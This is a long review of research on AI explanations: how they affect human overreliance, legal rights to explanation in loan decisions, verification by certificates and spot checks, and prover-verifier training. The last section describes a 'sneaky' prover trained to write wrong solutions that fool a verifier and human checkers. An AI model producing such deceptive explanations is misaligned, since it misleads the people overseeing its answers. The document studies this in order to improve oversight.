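| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

People in every group clearly distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Written explanations had no detectable effect on overreliance. Warren and colleagues attribute people's success to the documents, and nearly two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. But every group had access to them, so the study doesn't show how people would have done without them.

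The written explanations made participants less likely to open every document. Without one, 83% did, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. A summary saves time, but people who read only the summary depend on the AI to have interpreted the documents correctly.

### What the studies add up to

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of many experiments. On average, people did better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains from explanations, so even this small gain may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

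Explanations seem more clearly linked to how people feel. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people tend to trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable, though results varied widely between studies. Greater trust helps if people were too suspicious of a good system, but does harm if the system is bad.

Averages can also hide the cases where explanations help. Fok and Weld list 29 results from experiments in which an AI explained its advice. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and people working alone. In three, they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The other five were successes, and Fok and Weld classified the explanation in all five as helping people check the answer.

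### Whether poor explanations or careless users are to blame

Highlighted words are a thin explanation of why a review is negative, and supporters of explainable AI can object that these experiments gave crude explanations to people with little reason to care. But Bansal and colleagues also tested highlights chosen by a person, and these did not make people significantly more accurate than the AI's highlights did. The person had picked a convincing phrase for each possible answer, including the wrong ones. A convincing explanation is good evidence only if wrong answers seldom come with one, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed. Making every explanation more convincing therefore doesn't help. The experiment leaves open whether people would benefit from explanations that look worse when the answer is wrong. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants said they had caught errors in the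 AI's logic by reading its explanations.

The data give more support to the complaint about inattention. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 49% without AI to 8% with ordinary explanations. Cognitive forcing raised it to 27%, recovering a little under half of the loss. Some participants may still have paid little attention, since people can wait 30 seconds without thinking about the problem.

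Carelessness is a less convincing explanation of Bansal and colleagues' results, because they paid people for each correct answer and told them after each answer whether it was right. On the reviews, people earned an extra bonus only above 90% accuracy, which nobody could reach by always following an AI that was right 84% of the time. Spending longer on a decision is not enough to make it more accurate. In the experiment with persuasive explanations, people who saw the most persuasive ones took much longer to decide but were no more accurate.

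*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the right support may also depend on the task. People who read an explanation of a book review's tone can already judge tone themselves, but most people cannot tell at a glance whether an argument on a law school test is sound. Similarly, the loan officer can judge a file more easily when it resembles hundreds he has handled than when it comes from an unusual business whose accounts he struggles to follow.

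Engaging with explanations also takes effort. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, calls user engagement "a precious commodity". If the officer has to study each explanation for as long as he would have needed to judge the application himself, he may make fewer mistakes, but the model will not save him any time.

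## Reasons owed to a person about whom a machine decides

Unlike the loan officer, the applicant doesn't use the bank's model and can't overrule it. The workplace studies suggest that the bank could make her more willing to accept a refusal by explaining it in detail and with some sympathy, but whether people accept a decision doesn't show whether it was fair. What the bank owes her is a moral and legal question that a survey of how applicants feel cannot answer.

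### The need to plan and to object

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, two officers arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and a year later the state executes him. He could not have followed rules nobody had told him, and he cannot show he is innocent of a charge he doesn't know. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh finds a milder version of his problem in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced a statistical model for rating teachers and used it to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

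Vredenburgh argues that Josef K. and the teachers lacked "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan around them and get mistakes or unfairness corrected. These abilities support one another. The applicant would be unwise to spend two years paying off debts to meet the bank's limit if a clerical error could get her next application rejected and she could not get it corrected.

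Because a right restricts what other people may do, Vredenburgh thinks anyone who proposes one must show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that its burdens are tolerable for everyone. She limits the right to explanation to institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid. These can be private companies as well as government offices. A bank would count where people need credit to carry out their plans.

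She argues that such institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. The first gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need to criticise the rule or show that someone misapplied it. The second describes what generally leads to the outcome that the rule rewards. The bank might tell the applicant that it refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income because such borrowers often fall behind, and that people who clear old debts before taking on new ones are more likely to keep up.

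To object to a decision, a person needs to know which facts counted against her and why the decision-maker thought they mattered. Vredenburgh illustrates this with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him, and he learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected unlawful discrimination and complained to the federal agency responsible. Most people in Behm's position would not have known that they had grounds to complain. Similarly, someone who loses a job offer over her credit score may not realise that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one.

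### What explanations cost

A simple explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, while only an expert may be able to follow a complete one. Tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh therefore proposes that institutions explain their general rules and that people have free access to experts who can help them use the explanations.

Knowing the general rules a program follows can help people correct its mistakes. An Australian government program for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across every fortnight, so seasonal workers received debt notices for fortnights in which they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing exactly how the program had handled their own files. People also need help from experts, as became clear when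 Indiana automated decisions about welfare. People there received notices that said "failure to cooperate", and they no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing.

The Australian method could be described in a sentence, but a bank's model may be too complex for that. Vredenburgh suggests that an institution could make decisions with a complex model and explain them with a simpler one that gives similar results. But suppose the simpler model refuses people above the 40% limit and gives the same result as the complex one on 95% of applications. If the complex model refuses someone at 35%, the simpler one can't explain why. Even when both refuse an applicant, the complex model may have done so because of something other than her debts.

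Vredenburgh acknowledges that a misleading simplification can create an illusion of understanding. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes harm or concerns something people are entitled to, she would forbid processes too opaque for people to learn how to comply with the rules. She would accept rougher explanations for benefits people are not entitled to. The explanation required for a loan decision therefore depends largely on whether a loan is an entitlement, and societies can reasonably disagree about that.

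*No right to an explanation*, an article in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions. Vredenburgh herself warns that explanations are sometimes the wrong remedy. If there is no appeals process, knowing the reason for a refusal won't help a person overturn it. And if people desperately need advice on how to win one of a few places, it may be better to create more places.

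### Whether machines face a higher standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, 2019) argues that people demand more transparency from machines than from human decision-makers. It reviews evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, even to the person making them. A loan officer is expected to explain a decision by giving reasons that refer to his aims and beliefs, not by describing what happened in his brain. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form instead of describing the machine's internal workings. If, as Mercier and Sperber claim, people often make up their reasons afterwards, the standard applied to humans may be even lower than it looks.

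One reply is that the right to explanation need not differ for machines. Vredenburgh's argument applies equally to a bureaucracy that uses no computers. She does say that the requirements for algorithms should be as strict as those for people, and possibly stricter, partly because programmers can explain algorithms easily. That last claim is too optimistic about complex models, but machines do have the advantage that a bank can rerun its model with a different income and see whether the result changes, whereas an officer who remembers the first application can't judge the changed one afresh.

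There are also reasons to require more explanation for a machine's decisions than for a person's. An unfair officer affects only the applications he handles, but a model can repeat the same mistake at every branch. A manager can question an officer about an odd decision, and the officer may worry about his reputation if he cannot defend it. Concern for reputation doesn't restrain a model, so the bank may have to explain more about it to give applicants the same protection.

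The complaint about double standards is more convincing when explaining a decision would require the bank to give up a more accurate model. The bank would then refuse loans to some people who would have repaid, and an officer who replaced the model might be no easier to understand. But the complaint is no argument against telling applicants the facts, the rule and the reasons for the rule, because applicants can reasonably ask a human officer for these too. Vredenburgh and Zerilli's group seem fairly close on this point.

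### What the law requires

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act give people a claim to some kind of explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also does so in the United States.

| Law | Who has the claim | What the organisation must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | That the decision was automated, the logic involved, and its significance and expected consequences | The full algorithm, and trade secrets or other people's data if a regulator or court agrees |
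| AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone subject to such a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Whatever other EU law, or national law compatible with it, exempts |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Anyone whom a lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons | How or why each factor counted against the applicant |

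Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Its preamble mentions one but isn't binding, and Article 15 refers only to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this wording gives people a genuine right to an explanation.

The case concerned a woman whom the judgment calls CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what information she needed. His list included her data, the mathematical formula and the value she had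 received for each factor. He also wanted her to see other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether Dun & Bradstreet was telling the truth.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the firm might satisfy the law by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. The firm would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the good score it had sent her.

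Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally did. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful, but CK may be unable to check this herself and may have to rely on the regulator or the court.

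Article 22 generally protects people from significant decisions made solely by machines. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person affected explicitly consents. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, that person can ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result. The Court reasoned that she could not use these rights properly without understanding the decision.

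A bank cannot necessarily avoid these duties by having an officer sign the refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. But if the officer really judges the application himself, the applicant has no claim to an explanation under this part of Article 15, so to that extent the GDPR does hold machines to a higher standard than people.

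Article 86 of the AI Act could help her, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It requires the organisation that used the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations", and it covers most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. A contributor to AlgoSoc expects it to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

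It is also doubtful that she could use Article 86 in December 2026. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the social affairs ministry, told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind, including the rule that classifies them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027, though it did not postpone Article 86 itself. It also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. On a plain reading, a bank that uses an existing model therefore does not yet owe her an explanation under Article 86.

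The July regulation came from a package of proposals from November 2025, which according to the law firm DORDA (2026) also covered the GDPR. But the regulation amends only the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, so the GDPR rights do not depend on the new dates.

The American rules are older and apply equally to loan officers and models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can amend, sets out the details. In early 2025, it generally gave a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of the decision. The lender could give its reasons with the decision or tell her she had 60 days to ask for them. It wasn't enough to say only that she had failed to reach the required score or to meet the lender's internal standards.

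The official commentary on Regulation B added that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that more than four were unlikely to help the applicant. But a lender could write "length of residence" without telling the applicant that she had lived at her address for too short a time. She would learn what the lender had considered, but not the standard it had applied or why length of residence should matter. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets her obtain a free copy of any credit report the lender relied on and dispute errors in it.

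### What reasons do in law

Legal systems required people to give reasons long before computers made decisions. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four functions of this practice. Having to give reasons makes decision-makers slow down and take more care, so their decisions are better and fairer. Reasons also help people exercise their due process rights to be heard and to challenge a decision. They show respect for both parties as people who act on reasons. And they support the decision-maker's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they can see grounds for them.

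Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations of AI given to the public serve only the last of these functions. A model's output doesn't improve because somebody will read an explanation of it. Feature attribution methods give clues to how the model works that experts can investigate but most applicants can't interpret. Replacing the human decision-maker also removes one of the parties whose agency the reasons were supposed to respect. Language models can make a wrong answer sound convincing, so an explanation may increase the system's authority without making its decisions better.

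The argument is weakest on the first function, because a bad reason can embarrass the people who build a model and choose to use it, even though it can't embarrass the model. If a bank knows it will have to tell applicants that their postcodes counted against them, its staff may decide to leave postcodes out of the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention such effects on designers and deployers, but say only that they need more study and are probably small, without offering the measurements needed to settle the question.

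Their criticism about due process applies mainly to techniques that approximate an opaque model, not to a short list of rules that the bank really follows or a letter in which bank staff set out the figures and the policy. The Australians who received mistaken debt notices didn't need a technical chart or much expertise once they knew how the program had calculated their income. CK received an explanation that did not fit the decision, but the courts could examine the discrepancy because she had a legal claim to an explanation.

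As for respect, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues leave open whether a machine could acknowledge a person's agency. But the bank can address the applicant as someone entitled to reasons, whether or not it used a model.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues have good reason to worry about authority, though some of their evidence is thin, such as Eiband and colleagues' small experiment with the nutrition app. They are more persuasive when they observe that the bank and the applicant have opposing interests. The applicant wants grounds to challenge the refusal, while the bank, which usually chooses the explanation, would prefer her to accept the refusal.

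Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they propose no alternative. Their argument is a good reason not to leave explanations entirely to software or to the bank's discretion, but it gives the applicant no reason to prefer an unexplained refusal.

### Advice on what to change

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In one example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have received the loan if she had earned £45,000. They argued that this could help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it and see what to change to get a different result. If the applicant earns £50,000, for instance, she can tell that the bank has the wrong figure.

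Such explanations don't require people to understand the model, and a company can provide them without revealing much about how it works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also recommended giving people several, since more than one change might have led to approval. Their proposal is close to the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that CK could learn how different data would have affected her result.

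But a counterfactual can be true and useful while hiding an unfair rule. Suppose the bank's model allows repayments of up to 40% of income in the applicant's postcode and up to 45% everywhere else, and hers would come to 43%. Two statements are then true:

- If her repayments came to 40% of her income, the bank would have approved the loan.
- If she lived in another postcode, the bank would have approved the loan.

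If the bank gives her only the first, she may spend a year paying off debts without learning that it would have accepted her straight away if she had lived on the other side of town. The second would at least make her suspicious. But even if she saw both, she would not know why the bank treats the postcodes differently, or whether it has a good reason.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accepted that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to tell whether a system is biased. That evidence comes from comparing many decisions. Vredenburgh notes that the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law becomes suspicious of a hiring procedure if a protected group's success rate is less than about 80% of the most successful group's. An applicant cannot calculate these rates from her own rejection. An adviser who sees hundreds of cases has a better chance of noticing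 a pattern, which gives Vredenburgh another reason to want free experts.

Following the advice may also fail to make someone a better borrower. An applicant might improve her score by opening a credit card she doesn't need, which does nothing to help her repay a loan. This is why Vredenburgh wants people to learn what generally causes the outcomes the institution cares about, not just which inputs affect its model. The advice can also go out of date if the bank replaces its model while the applicant is paying off her debts. Meeting the old limit may then no longer be enough, unless the bank has committed to honouring the reason it gave her.

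### The parts of an adequate justification

To judge whether the refusal was acceptable, and to do something about it if it wasn't, the applicant needs five things from the bank:

- The facts it used, including those it bought from other companies or inferred. "Income £30,000, repayments £12,900 a year" lets her spot an error, while "financial circumstances" doesn't.
- The standard it applied to those facts, such as a limit of 40%, and any exceptions. If the limit depends on her postcode, she needs to know that too.
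- Why it considers the standard acceptable. It might show that borrowers above the limit default much more often, and explain why a less restrictive rule would not work as well. None of the three laws expressly requires this in the answer to an applicant, yet without it she may be no better placed than someone who knows only that he scored "red".
- Who answers for the decision. This should be a person or department with the power to change it, and the bank can't pass the responsibility to the model or to the company that sold it.
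- How to contest it, with a deadline and a person who will look at the case again. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, adds that people whom an algorithm has wronged should be able to obtain a correction and, if necessary, compensation.

Most of this would fit on a page, and the bank could write the third part once for everyone the standard applies to. The applicant could check the facts about herself against her payslips and loan statements. She would find it much harder to check the claim about default rates, because the evidence is in other people's files. A regulator or independent auditor with access to those files would have to test the claim for her.

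## How an explanation lets someone check an answer

The auditor at the bank wants to know whether a decision was correct, but he may have only a few minutes for each file, so he can't redo every decision himself. He can still do his job if checking an answer takes less work than finding it.

### Finding and checking

Suppose a head teacher has to fit 20 exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. There are 3²⁰ ways to assign the exams to slots, or about 3.5 billion, and every extra exam triples the number. Clever methods skip most of these, but in the worst case every known method still takes exponentially longer as exams are added. If a colleague hands her a finished timetable and 40 pairs of exams share a pupil, she only needs 40 comparisons to check that the exams in each pair are in different slots.

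The finished colouring is a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a correct answer quick to check. A path through a maze is another. Finding the path may require exploring every dead end, but it can be checked by tracing it once. Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to such certificates.

Many checks can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. A valid path proves that there is a way out of the maze, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none, because another path may work. Proving that there is no way out takes a different certificate, such as an unbroken line of wall between the start and the exit. Nobody knows a kind of certificate that would always give a short proof that an exam timetable is impossible. Likewise, if the auditor finds that the loan officer added up an applicant's debts wrongly, the officer's explanation fails, but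 the refusal may still be correct under another clause of the policy.

What counts as a certificate also depends on the question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to one exit would hardly help, but showing the shortest path to each exit would. The reader would still have to trust that each path is the shortest, because a path shows only that the exit is no farther away than the length of that path.

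### How an explanation helps someone who already has the facts

A line drawn through a maze adds no new fact about the maze, yet it helps people find the way out. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a proof of their point that an ideal reasoner learns nothing new from an explanation of this kind. Their reasoner knows how often each set of facts goes with each outcome, and always chooses the action with the best expected score. If *X* is the facts of the case, *Ŷ* the machine's prediction and *Z* an explanation computed from those two, then

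$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

where *R* is the reasoner's expected score with the information listed. For people, the explanation can still save work.

The same approach gives an upper limit on how much any explanation could help, which is the difference between the ideal reasoner's score with the facts of each case and the score from treating every case alike. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a physician uses chest X-rays and other records to decide whether to order a biopsy. She scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that doesn't, and 0.5 for ordering none. Ideal use of the records would add about 0.12 to her average score, roughly a quarter of what she would get by treating all patients alike. Feature attributions or similar past cases would add much less by themselves, so she would still have to study the records to get the full benefit.

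An explanation may point out something that a person's own judgment missed, or it may help her make better use of the information in front of her. Guo and colleagues estimated how much of this missed information the explanations supplied in two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they do badly without help. Heatmaps and similar reviews, shown as explanations, contained between 26% and 39% of the useful information that people's unaided judgments lacked. In the other, the Bansal group's experiment on the tone of beer and book reviews, most explanations contained almost none of it.

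| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 |
| Tone of book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 |
| Tone of beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 |

Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted the poor results for tone, though they applied it after the results were known. The good results call for caution because accuracy rose almost as much with random highlights as with real heatmaps, and the margins of error overlap. The random highlights contained no information about which words mattered, so perhaps any highlighting made people read more closely.

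### Do explanations help only when people can check them?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the machine's answer. For example, if a machine answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying so, people can verify the answer by reading it. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to verify that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

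An explanation can also expose a mistake, for instance by showing that a program diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom improves decisions, because machines often give wrong answers for reasons that look sensible. And if the reason looks bad, the answer may still be right, so the physician has to make the diagnosis herself and saves no time.

Their evidence is the table of 29 results. Only five of the explanations clearly helped people do better than both the AI and people working alone. Those five involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people could discuss with the AI. Most of the 21 failures involved feature attributions, often for predictions of things such as income, reoffending or apartment prices.

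In the three unclear results, the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation. These results came from the review and logic tasks of Bansal's group and from an image-sorting task that used similar pictures as explanations. They show that people and machines can complement each other without a checkable explanation, which doesn't contradict a theory about what explanations add.

The table is weaker evidence than its pattern suggests, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. For example, they classified an AI's arguments about long documents as uncheckable in an experiment where the arguments didn't help, and interactive arguments about long texts as checkable in one where they did. The chance to ask questions may well explain the difference, but the test would be fairer if outside judges classified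 the explanations before anyone ran the experiments.

Guo and colleagues also object that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't help someone check an answer. A summary of a model's accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, but low accuracy may prompt a loan officer to rely on what he knows about the applicant. This objection seems correct, though helping people check answers is probably still the most dependable way for an explanation to improve a decision.

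### What it costs to check

A checkable explanation is no use to someone who doesn't check it. Suppose a problem takes time *s* to solve alone, checking the machine's answer takes time *c*, and the machine is right with probability *p*. A person who checks every answer, and solves the problem herself whenever the check fails, spends on average

$$c + (1-p)\,s$$

This is less than *s* only if *c* is less than *ps*. If the machine is right 80% of the time and solving takes ten minutes, a two-minute check reduces the average to four minutes. A nine-minute check raises it to eleven, so she would do better to ignore the machine. But accepting every answer without checking takes no time, which will tempt anyone who doesn't much mind being wrong.

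*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and some read the path as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers.

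| Comparison | Size of maze | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn path against no explanation | 10 × 10 | No clear difference |
| Drawn path against no explanation | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Drawn path against no explanation | 50 × 50 | Lower with the path |
| Drawn path against written directions | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Lower with the drawn path |
| Bonus of 50 cents against 1 cent per maze | 50 × 50 | Lower with the larger bonus |

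The comparison with written directions is the most telling because they described the same kind of path as the drawing but did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. Written directions are tedious to follow across a large maze. The result for medium mazes contradicted the researchers' prediction. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough for the path to save much effort. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data.

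Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make mistakes impossible to overlook by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw it, and each saw only a few wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting them could easily be above zero. In the last experiment, people chose between doing mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing them with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written directions, so they seem to have recognised which explanation saved them work.

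These mazes were easier to check than most real problems. The path was always valid when the AI chose the right exit and always crossed a wall when it chose a wrong one, so participants never had to deal with a right answer that came with a bad explanation.

### Checking facts against documents

Questions of fact are closer to the auditor's work than mazes are. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

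The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations, shown without the AI's verdict, improved people's judgments without making them rely too much on the AI, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they followed it too often. But as people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards a verdict began to do harm.

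Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar difference. Their participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and another had a language model's explanation of the answer. People checked answers faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, with comparable accuracy. People given explanations were also faster, but they missed more errors. The comparison is a little unfair to explanations, because the researchers had told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The full article may still be best for complicated answers, since three paragraphs can leave out something important.

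These results fit the idea that people need something they can check, and that an argument for the answer can get in the way. A detailed record of the AI's steps doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who reviewed the work of an AI that operates a computer. Seeing the AI's steps gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on it too much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that an AI's hints helped when they made it easier to verify the right answer than to doubt one's first answer, for instance by pointing to one passage in a long text.

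### Spot checks

A reader may need to check only part of an answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses reviews in which a person asks a language model for details and checks them one at a time. The person accepts the answer once enough checks succeed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. The mathematics comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover who may be lying.

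One of their examples is a test for matrix multiplication, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. Multiplying two tables of 100 by 100 numbers in the ordinary way takes a million multiplications. To test a proposed product *C* of *A* and *B*, the checker picks a random list *r* of 100 zeros and ones and sees whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

The test takes about 30,000 multiplications. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time, whatever the error is. After five tests with fresh random lists, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all.

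Spot checks work less well when an error may be confined to one part of the answer. If a conference timetable has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one, checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the fault. To be 95% sure of catching it, the organiser would have to check 19 of the 20.

People also make mistakes while checking. If someone does each check correctly 98% of the time, and any mistake makes a correct answer look wrong, a correct answer passes five checks about 90% of the time but 20 checks only about 67% of the time. More checks catch more wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks can keep both kinds of error low enough, but they have to assume how reliable people are, and their simulations used language models in place of people.

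### When a right answer can convince a group

Psychologists studied a similar question about people long before anyone used AI for advice. On some problems, one member with the right answer is enough to bring a whole group round. Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues called the answers to such problems demonstrable. As Fok and Weld report, they gave four conditions:

- The group agrees on a language or a system of mathematics in which to discuss the problem.
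- The group has enough information to reach the answer within that system.
- Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
- The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

The card puzzle with vowels and even numbers meets these conditions, which helps explain why groups solve it so much more often than individuals. The conditions also explain why a certificate can fail. Someone who doesn't know what counts as a repayment can't check a calculation of the applicant's debts, even if it is correct. And if an AI gives only its conclusion, it hasn't shown anyone that the conclusion is right.

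Laughlin contrasted these problems with matters of judgment, such as which of two paintings is better, where a group can agree on an answer but nobody can demonstrate that it is correct. Fok and Weld put loan decisions and predictions of reoffending in this category. For loans this is only partly right, because the auditor can demonstrate that the bank's policy requires a refusal, though nobody can demonstrate that the applicant would have defaulted.

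The second condition fails for that forecast. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, and 20 of them will default. Whether a particular borrower defaults may depend on an illness or a redundancy next year, which isn't in the file. The best possible forecast is therefore a 20% risk for each applicant, and no explanation drawn from the files can show which 20 will default. Waiting for the outcome doesn't verify a single forecast either, since both repayment and default are consistent with a 20% risk. An explanation might reveal that the bank used the wrong income, but once the facts are right, nothing else in the file can settle whether the borrower will default. Forecasts of reoffending have the same difficulty.

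### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Even when a problem has a demonstrable answer, training can lead a language model to explain it so badly that nobody can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. As its training continued, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

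The researchers then trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller model, the verifier. The prover earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. These had to be correct when the prover played the helpful role and wrong when it played the "sneaky" role. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including the latest wrong solutions from the sneaky role.

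The training aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, however well the prover disguises it. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, this means that right answers would always come with a convincing explanation and wrong answers never would, though real models only approach this.

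People judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on, although the training had used only a small model as the judge. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study behind this result may have been flawed. Training became unstable when the verifier was very small, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

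The model trained to be checkable was more legible but less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the same answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a model trained in a similar way to Kirchner's got 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, so it isn't yet clear that the division removes the tax for human readers.

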